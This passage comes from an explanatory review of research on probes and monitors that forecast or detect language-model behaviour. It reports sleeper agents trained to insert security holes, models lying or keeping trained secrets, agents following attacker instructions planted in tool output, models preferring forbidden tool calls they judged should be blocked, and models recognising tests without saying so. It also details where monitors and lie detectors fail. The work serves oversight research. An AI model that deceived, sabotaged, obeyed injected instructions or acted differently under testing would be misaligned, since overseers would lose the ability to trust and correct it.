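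In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the activation vector from just before the model mentioned one candidate with the vector from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. This fits the idea that the signal for which candidate the model mentions next has little to do with its decision. The researchers are more cautious, because they hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect, and because a separate attempt to steer the model's answers failed.

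The same problem affects some near-perfect readings taken at the end of a prompt. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions immediately and probed the last token of the prompt. Their probes predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on every set of questions. These probes do predict behaviour, but the choice is also the next thing the model writes, so predicting it hardly requires a probe. Han and colleagues also probed the end of the prompt, but before the model had reasoned about the question, and their probe predicted its eventual answer to four-option questions only 26.6% of the time. The two experiments used different models and probes, so the contrast is only suggestive.

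### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues also report a contrary result. They gave four-option MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. They used the kind of probe that had worked for Boppana and colleagues, which combines the activations of all the tokens so far. They took readings wherever the model would, within the next 64 tokens, mention an option letter that differed from its final answer.

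This time the probes could read both targets, though the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The probe for the next mention beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. The experiment used 467 questions, and the researchers fixed the analysis rules before generating the data.

The probe for the final answer did more than repeat the text. It gained 40 percentage points even on readings taken before the model had mentioned any option letter. Always guessing the last letter mentioned would have gained only about 18 points across all readings. The probe also predicted the model's choice rather than the correct answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, where assuming a correct answer would always fail, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer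 only 11.5% of the time.

This is good evidence that activations can forecast a choice before the model states it. It doesn't establish that the forecast required activations, because the written reasoning can reveal which option a model favours without using its letter. The researchers compared the probe with copying the last letter mentioned, but not with the predictions of a capable reader given the reasoning so far.

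The difference between 63 and 23 points also exaggerates the contrast between the two targets. The final answer stays the same throughout a run, so the probe needs to find only one letter per question. Because the next mention keeps changing, even a predictor that knew the best single letter for each question would be right about it only 57.7% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore don't treat the difference as a measure of how much information the activations contain about each target.

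The researchers couldn't determine why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the probe, the reading positions and the use of reasoning mode had all changed at once. To try to separate the effect of the model from that of the task, they tested two models on both DecisionDepth and MMLU with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the new probes for the next mention failed to train reliably, so those runs produced no usable comparison. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was easier to read than its next mention, although the same model had shown the opposite on DecisionDepth. If that result holds, a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers wrote the rules for that run after some of its training checks had failed, and they label it exploratory.

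Earlier probes had found the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B's activations on DecisionDepth almost every time, so the later probes must have failed because of the new method, not because the information was missing. Han and colleagues studied only four models, three of them from the same family, with between four and eight billion weights each. Their DecisionDepth results cover only runs in which the model named a wrong option before answering correctly. They don't claim that their confound explains the early forecasts that other researchers have reported on easy questions, and they think both findings can be true.

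### What the prompt already gives away

*Why2Speak* studies an assistant that follows a conversation among several people and has to decide whether to speak now or stay silent. It might need to speak because the group has accepted a wrong deadline, for example. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the points in the data. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or decide immediately. The probes predict what the model decides, whether or not that decision is right.

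When the model reasoned first, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the conversation reached 0.631. The difference is no larger than the variation between repeated splits of the data. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

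The researchers tested the probe separately within each type of situation, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Testing it on all the situations together would have made the early readings look stronger, because many of the moments for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue. The probe could have scored well just by distinguishing the two kinds of text.

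A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt identified which of five types of situation the model was facing with an accuracy of 0.506, compared with 0.20 for guessing and about 0.29 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335. But anyone could determine the type of situation, at least roughly, by reading the conversation. Before the model reasoned, its activations seem to have encoded the type of situation but, as far as the probe could detect, not what the model would do.

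The decision may have formed more gradually than these figures suggest. The probe reads a single token, which is a weak method in the middle of a chain of thought, and the readings come from only 196 examples. In another experiment, the model's decision changed in 40.3% of cases when the researchers replaced its reasoning with neutral filler, but in only 27.7% when they kept the first half. The first half therefore seems to influence the decision, even though the probe at the halfway point predicted the decision no better than word counts from the prompt did.

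The final reading of 0.976 needs a different baseline because the word counter used only the conversation, while the activations by then also reflected the finished reasoning. Someone who read that reasoning might have predicted the decision just as well. The study warns that a probe at this point may recover what the model has just written.

The researchers also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. At the end of the prompt, a probe predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from word counts. But the decision is the next token, so the probe gives little advance warning. The direct version was better at the task than the version that reasoned first. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9%, and interrupted wrongly only slightly more often (27.6% compared with 23.2%). However, it gives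 developers no reasoning to inspect.

### Probes against classifiers that read text

Word counts are an easy baseline to beat. An overseer who can run a probe can usually also have a language model read the same text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models at detecting conversations in which an AI model's response could have serious consequences. A complaint about a dangerous building site counts as high-stakes, but a quarrel over where to have dinner doesn't, even if the wording is desperate.

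The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues trained them on synthetic conversations and tested them on other material, including medical notes and real requests to chatbots. The best probes were about as good as text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion weights. Large prompted models, including Llama-3.3-70B itself, generally did better. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier caught 55%.

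The probe's advantage is that it needs about a million times less computation than the text classifiers, because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. The researchers also combined the two methods by sending the cases that the probe found hardest to classify to a language model and averaging the two scores. With the same amount of computation, this worked better than either method alone. It helped even when the language model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But two text classifiers might complement each other in the same way, so this doesn't prove that the activations contain information missing from the text.

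The target in this study is a property of the text, because another language model assigned the labels by reading the conversations. A text classifier therefore has access to everything that determines the right answer. The classifier could be at more of a disadvantage when forecasting a model's own choices, which also depend on that model's weights. The study provides good evidence about how much compute monitoring takes, but little about whether activations help to predict behaviour.

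### New prompts and new models

A probe can also beat a text-only baseline on one set of prompts and lose most of its advantage on another. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, the set in which harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which other researchers built differently. The table gives the AUROC on each set. The last row is his best text-only classifier, which counts short sequences of characters.

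| Predictor | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead fell from 0.18 to 0.03, within the margin of error. Only the largest model's probe kept a lead of 0.20. Tsatsos describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues with a more negative result, in which simple word counts did as well as the probes and both failed on new kinds of prompt.

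The alarm thresholds transferred even less well than the rankings. Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't reveal this failure. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sounded harmful but weren't. In both collections, the probes' target is a property of the prompt.

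In *Why2Speak*, where the target is the model's own decision, the probe failed when the input format changed. It was trained on scenarios shortened to three lines and did little better than chance on complete conversations. New probes trained on complete conversations worked, and before the reasoning began they found a modest signal that the text-only baseline had missed. The information was present in both formats, but the direction learned from one didn't work on the other. An overseer can fix this only with labelled examples from the setting where the model will act. A small number may help, since McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved their probes significantly. With more examples, the probes did better than the best prompted language model.

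Developers also replace their models, so a predictor trained on one version has to work on the next. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was a chat model, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Further training had rotated the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03.

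The geometry explains part of this. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the direction between them rotates by an angle $\theta$, the old probe still measures a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between the clouds. With the formula that relates this distance to the AUROC, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of

$$d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\approx 1.81$$

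standard deviations. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces this to $1.81\times 0.866\approx 1.57$, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. Even a large rotation therefore does little damage. On the models trained to imitate reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, which is more than the angle alone predicts. Some of the rotation was probably in directions to which the probe is insensitive.

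This works only when both models descend from the same base. Models trained independently have different coordinates, and often different numbers of activations, so a probe trained on one can't be used directly on another. Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each activation vector by its angles to the vectors for a fixed set of reference prompts, typically 300. Each model processes the same reference prompts, so the lists of angles are comparable. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another model's angles without new labels.

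One control experiment trained probes on one model to predict the correct option on trivia questions, then applied them to other models. On two-option questions from MMLU, the AUROC was 0.962 on the original model and 0.959 on the others. On TruthfulQA it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so the transferred probes kept only 58% of their advantage over guessing. Probes trained on the new models could still read the correct option easily, so the information was again present and the transferred probes missed it. All of these probes predict a fact about the question, not a model's choice, though the method could in principle be used for choices too. An overseer who can't label a new model's behaviour would have no way to know whether a transferred probe still worked well, as on MMLU, or had degraded, as on TruthfulQA.

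### Asking the model

A model's activations determine what it does, so an overseer might be able to ask the model to predict itself instead of reading its activations. If models have some access to their own tendencies, they should predict themselves better than an outsider with the same record of their past behaviour could. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first model's answers. The questions were about short outputs, such as the second character of the first model's next word, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. Both models had to reply without reasoning. They always predicted behaviour, which the researchers checked by running the first model on the prompt.

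Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%.

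Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Memorised facts about itself would be hard-pressed to explain this result. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then works out the requested property of that answer.

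That mechanism would work only for answers short enough to compute in a single pass, and the models did fail on longer ones. They couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than by always giving the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer, which is closer to what an overseer would want to know. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The researchers point out that in the simple cases where self-prediction worked, anyone could just run the model to see its answer.

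Later tests have been less favourable to self-prediction. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had a Llama model and a Qwen model explain their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model had a consistent advantage in explaining its own behaviour. General ability mattered at least as much as whether the model was explaining itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to forecast how often they would show various behaviours, and measured the correlation between forecasts and results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they had a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. An outside model with the same record did better, at 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the models gained nothing from the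 record being their own.

The same study also ran the models on newly generated scenarios that resembled the test. This method took the most compute and had an average correlation of only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 on one group of tests about harmful behaviour by agents. Running a copy of the model is therefore a much weaker method when the overseer has to guess the model's inputs.

The activations may still contain useful information that a model fails to report, just as people can't report most of what happens in their brains. A probe could read that information, and it doesn't depend on the model answering honestly. But these results give little sign that models can generally report more about their future behaviour than an informed outsider can infer, which removes one reason for optimism.

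Questions are more useful after the model has answered. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked models roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability that the model would reply "yes" to each, and trained a linear classifier on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. On open-ended questions, this classifier consistently beat a linear classifier trained on the model's activations at the last token. It may be easier to learn from 50 probabilities than from several thousand activations, or the follow-up questions may prompt the model to do further computation that the original activations don't reflect.

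The target is the correctness of an answer that the model has already given, so this is detection. The study includes one measure that an overseer could obtain in advance, the model's stated confidence before it sees its own answer, but this would be almost useless to a Newcomb predictor. On maths problems, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for the full set of follow-up questions. On programming problems, it was no better than guessing.

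### Checking a claimed forecast

A reader can test a claim that a probe forecasts a model's choices by working through these points.

1. Check that the labels record what the model went on to do, and not whether a prompt is harmful or an answer is correct.
2. Count the tokens between the reading and the choice. If the model is about to name an option, look for a second probe trained on the next mention at the same position.
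3. Ask what a text-only predictor achieved with everything the model had read and written by then, including any reasoning. A capable language model is a better test than word counts.
4. Check that the researchers chose the layer and the threshold without using the test data, and that a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments it did, because models tend to discuss options in order, and the researchers set that result aside.
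5. If the claim is that the model hasn't yet decided, look for evidence that the probe could have found a decision, such as a planted signal that it detects.
6. Look for a test on prompts from another source with the threshold unchanged, and work out the number of false alarms at the rate at which the behaviour really occurs.
7. Compare the forecast with what the overseer would learn by running a copy of the model on the same prompt.

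## Experiments on hidden intentions and harmful acts

### What it would take to read an intention

A forecast is more useful for a hidden plan that the overseer would forbid than for a routine choice, such as calling a search tool or choosing option B, which a model usually has no reason to hide. If the model's written output gives no sign of the plan but its activations reveal it, the overseer can stop the model before it acts.

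A probe for an intention has to detect a state that exists before the act, and it has to respond specifically to that intention. If it responds just as strongly when a model writes dialogue for a villain, an overseer can learn little from its alarms about what the model will do. The state should also predict the act in unfamiliar situations. An agent that intends to steal money might use a bank transfer one day and a false invoice the next, so a probe that detects only suspicious transfers hasn't found the intention to steal.

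Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They compare it with simpler kinds of deception in animals. A stick insect's shape misleads predators involuntarily. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently if she expected him to see through the bluff. A single act rarely shows which kind of deception is involved, so someone has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, for example, it is probably acting from habit.

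### Forecasting sabotage by sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tried to predict sabotage by models that Anthropic researchers had trained to commit it. These "sleeper agents" wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security holes when it gave the year as 2024. With either year in the prompt, they gave normal answers to questions unrelated to coding.

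The researchers made a probe from two one-line exchanges in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in the first and "yes" in the second, and neither exchange mentions code, dates or sabotage. The probe's direction is the final activation of the first exchange minus that of the second. They applied the probe to the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that lead to sabotage from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

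The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding even when the year was 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the date. It also didn't separate the prompts in a model without the sleeper training. Other controls were less reassuring. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Directions taken from questions with obvious factual answers reached 0.987. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't lead to sabotage was sometimes the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions captured it.

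Anthropic's researchers suggest that inserting the trigger may have made the signal so prominent. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have a similar signal. An overseer of such a model would also have no triggered prompts to check the probe on.

### Detecting lies after the model has told them

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect lies in responses that a model had already written. They trained it on unfinished factual statements, each paired with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The probe scores each token of a new response and averages the scores. Their tests included role-play scenarios and a simulated trading firm, where a model that has traded on inside information must report to its boss.

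They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold should have been a value that 99% of ordinary responses fall below when each response's token scores are averaged. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores, which gives long responses more weight. With the threshold set as intended, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in the role-play scenarios, down from 96%. The mistake affected only the threshold, not how the probe ranked the responses.

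Later tests found other weaknesses. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also cite Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told because of a prompt or their training, on which these probes did little better than chance in many settings. Using probes, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, detected deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy in reasoning models with more than seven billion weights, 70–80% in ordinary models of that size, and no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion weights. They then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and looked for another. They found from 20 directions in one model to nearly 100 in others, so two probes with the same accuracy may detect different things.

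For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues built two collections of lies. For the first, they prompted 31 models of very different sizes to lie about trivia the models knew. For the second, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to keep a secret. For example, one version uses the feminine form when it translates a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, it states that it knows the gender and that it should deny knowing.

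The researchers compared the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with two detectors that use follow-up questions after the model's response. One uses the question "did you lie?" and probes the activations at the answer. The other uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and only the probabilities of the answers. The table compares results for the trained secrets with those for prompted lies by the same models before the secrecy training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

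| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

To find out why the detectors did worse, the researchers prompted a model without the secrecy training to keep the gender secret. The probe on the response still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The probe used after the question "did you lie?" scored 0.85, so the secrecy training seems to have caused its decline. The researchers had retrained every detector for each version of the model, so the decline wasn't just due to applying an old probe to a new model.

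An overseer could in principle use a good lie detector to predict what a model will do, by asking the model what it plans to do and checking whether the answer is a lie. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from supporting confident claims about what a model believes. They think weaker evidence could still be useful alongside other auditing tools. They found that every method detected prompted lies better in more capable models, which is encouraging, but they didn't test whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

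### A safety judgment that doesn't control the action

A probe that correctly reads a model's view of an action can still be wrong about whether the model will take it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models scenarios in which a tool call was possible but against the rules, for instance because it would send data to someone not authorized to receive it. They presented each scenario in two ways. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block the call. In the other, it chose its next action, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the forbidden call and the alternatives.

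All three models preferred to make the call in at least some scenarios where they correctly judged that it should be blocked. This happened in 16 of 60 test scenarios for Qwen3-32B, 35 of 60 for Mistral-Small-3.2 and all 60 for Gemma3-27B. A predictor that read Gemma's judgment perfectly and forecast its choices from that judgment would have been wrong in every scenario.

If the probe is perfect, the accuracy in the earlier two-stage formula equals $s$, here the probability that the model acts in line with its judgment. In these scenarios, $s$ was 0 for Gemma, at most 0.42 for Mistral and at most 0.73 for Qwen. An overseer could correct the forecasts for Gemma by reversing them, but would first have to observe what Gemma does.

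One possible explanation is that the models stop representing the safety problem when they switch from judging to choosing. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activations from the judging task and applied it, unchanged, to activations from the choosing task. It could still distinguish permitted calls from forbidden ones, with an AUROC of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model. The probe uses activations from before the model chooses, but its labels record whether the rules permit the call, so it neither predicts nor detects the model's action.

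The information was present but had little influence on the choice. The researchers found one direction in the activations that pushed the judgment towards "block" and another that pushed the model away from the forbidden call. At equal strength, the judgment direction had at most 3.6% of the other direction's effect on the model's preference. However, a written statement that the action was blocked strongly affected the preference in all three models. A model that writes down its verdict and then reads it may therefore act differently from one whose verdict exists only in its activations.

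The experiment shows that an overseer who wants to forecast an agent's actions should train a probe on actions, or at least check how closely actions follow the judgments a probe reads. Because the experiment used fixed candidate calls in a simulated workspace, it doesn't show how often agents knowingly break rules in practice.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used labels that recorded what an agent later did. In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B received tool output containing an attacker's instructions. A probe read the agent's activations before its next action and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempted each case ten times, with some randomness.

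The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen in advance to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the evidence insufficient.

An example shows how both results are possible. Suppose there are 100 harmless runs, of which six score higher than every harmful run and 94 score lower than every harmful run. Each harmful run outranks 94% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But if the overseer can accept only five false alarms, the threshold has to be above at least one of those six harmless runs, and therefore above every harmful run, so the alarm misses all the harmful runs.

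Reading a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If each reading of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one in ten readings is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Gao therefore counted false alarms by case rather than by reading, because an operator would have to review or stop a whole task. In the same experiment, two other monitors had thresholds intended to give false alarms in 10% of cases, but they gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%.

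Setting a threshold also takes a minimum number of harmless examples. Suppose an overseer sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate at some lower threshold is $\alpha$, the chance that none of the $m$ cases exceeds that lower threshold is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate at the chosen threshold is no higher than $\alpha$, the overseer needs

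$$m \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

This gives 59 cases for a 5% rate and 29 for a 10% rate. In an experiment on web agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases and so set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874. Forecasting refusals worked better. A monitor that combined activations with the text identified 71.9% of upcoming refusals at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

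### Forecasting whether a model recognises a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it acts in use. Overseers therefore want to know when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Asking the model in a separate conversation doesn't settle this, because the question itself may make the model suspect a test.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that do this. Further training removed most comments about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The predictors used activations from before the sign appeared, so they were forecasting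 it.

The model used the sign largely as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the sign to 5.0% of answers normally and to 94.3% when the prompt said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said it wasn't one, the rate was below 1% on every set of prompts where the researchers tried this. Without either statement, the model added the sign mainly when the format resembled an exam, including in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions. The sign is therefore a good label for whether the model recognises a test question, but a poorer one for whether it suspects that someone is testing its ethics.

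The researchers tested ten linear probes, all built from the Qwen model before the new training. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which that model openly commented on tests. Four others were built from prompts that stated whether the model was being evaluated or used by real people, and three of these probes came from other researchers' work. The table also includes the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The columns give the AUROC on real chatbot conversations (WildChat), reasoning puzzles (BBH) and two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. All readings come from just before the model starts to reason.

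| Predictor | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| One borrowed direction | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best Jacobian Lens reading | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The four directions based on explicit statements had medians from 0.45 to 0.56, and all four scored below 0.5 on WildChat. Even 0.661 may be too high, because it is the best result from ten probes at the most favourable of several positions. The BBH scores may also reflect the wording of the prompts, which begin with either "Answer" or "Make". That word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

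The borrowed direction was an excellent probe on BBH but did no better than guessing on the other three sets, so testing it only on BBH would have been misleading. The earlier experiments on harmful prompts showed that a probe can keep working after further training of the model, so the change of model probably doesn't fully explain the failures. The cues also differed. A direction learned from "you are talking to an evaluator" may not respond when a model infers a test from a multiple-choice format, even if researchers call both evaluation awareness. An overseer checking a transferred probe therefore needs labelled examples that contain the kind of cue the model will meet.

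Donnelly and colleagues withheld the section-sign labels from the probes, so the low scores don't show that the activations lacked the information. A probe trained on those labels might have done much better. The borrowed direction did affect the model's behaviour. Adding it to the activations raised the share of WildChat answers containing the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. Perhaps a large artificial shift along this direction changes the answer, but prompts naturally differ mostly along other directions.

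### Planted intentions and natural ones

To measure how well a probe detects a model's intentions, researchers need examples in which they know what the model intended. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough reliable examples of strategic deception. They suspect that a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may be producing a learned response rather than planning to deceive. If so, a probe that detects the trigger's effect may not be able to detect strategic deception.

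Some tests also give the model a character to play, which makes it unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone. An author who writes a liar's lines isn't lying to the reader. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were safe. When the researchers asked it who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In the trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

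A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably accepted the claim, in which case it wasn't lying about its identity. A response can also be mislabelled as a lie because the recorded correct answer is wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one part of Liars' Bench, it disagreed with the recorded correct answer in 34% of the examples marked as lies.

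Training a model to have a secret doesn't remove these doubts. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One earlier model, trained to treat every user as female, still assumed that the user was male 23% of the time on new kinds of request. The researchers' own models did better, and those based on Qwen 3.6 used the intended gender in 78% of cases. But the researchers identified lies mainly by reading the models' reasoning, so they would have left out any lie that the reasoning didn't reveal. A language model that read the same reasoning detected the selected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and the researchers warn that this is partly due to their selection method.

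The main reply is that only planted cases have known answers. An apparent lie in ordinary use is hard to label because the model may be mistaken, repeating a habit or following an instruction it misread. With a planted trigger, researchers know which prompts will set it off, and the section sign gives them a label for every answer. These labels let them compare methods fairly and find mistakes.

This reply justifies using planted cases, but it doesn't justify expecting a probe to be as accurate on natural deception. A low score on planted cases is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector might recognise every strategic lie and still miss a conditioned response, because the two may have little in common inside the model. They accept that probes trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test whether they do. A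 developer would want such a test before delaying a release because of a probe's reading.

Researchers can make planted cases harder and more varied. Cooney and colleagues propose a contest in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch them. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says. An overseer can also avoid part of the problem by forecasting the act itself. For example, Gao didn't have to decide whether an agent intended to help the attacker, because the record showed whether it had carried out the attacker's goal. But a record can provide labels only for acts that have already happened, so to forecast a model's first attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, an overseer would have to train the probe on staged attempts.

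## Audits and monitoring of models in use

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, but auditors of a new model often begin with a strange transcript and don't yet know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for this situation. Anthropic used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A natural language autoencoder translates one activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, and nobody has to label examples or choose a property to look for.

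The method uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. For an activation vector $h$ from a single token, it works as follows.

1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put $h$ where that token's own vector would normally go.
2. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the text that produced $h$.
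3. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}$, its estimate of $h$.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and earns more reward when its description lets the reconstructor get closer to $h$.

The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

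$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.70. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The verbalizer therefore learned to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before it learned anything from reconstruction, so the plausibility of its descriptions is weak evidence that they are right. The descriptions don't seem to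 contain a hidden code for the reconstructor, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

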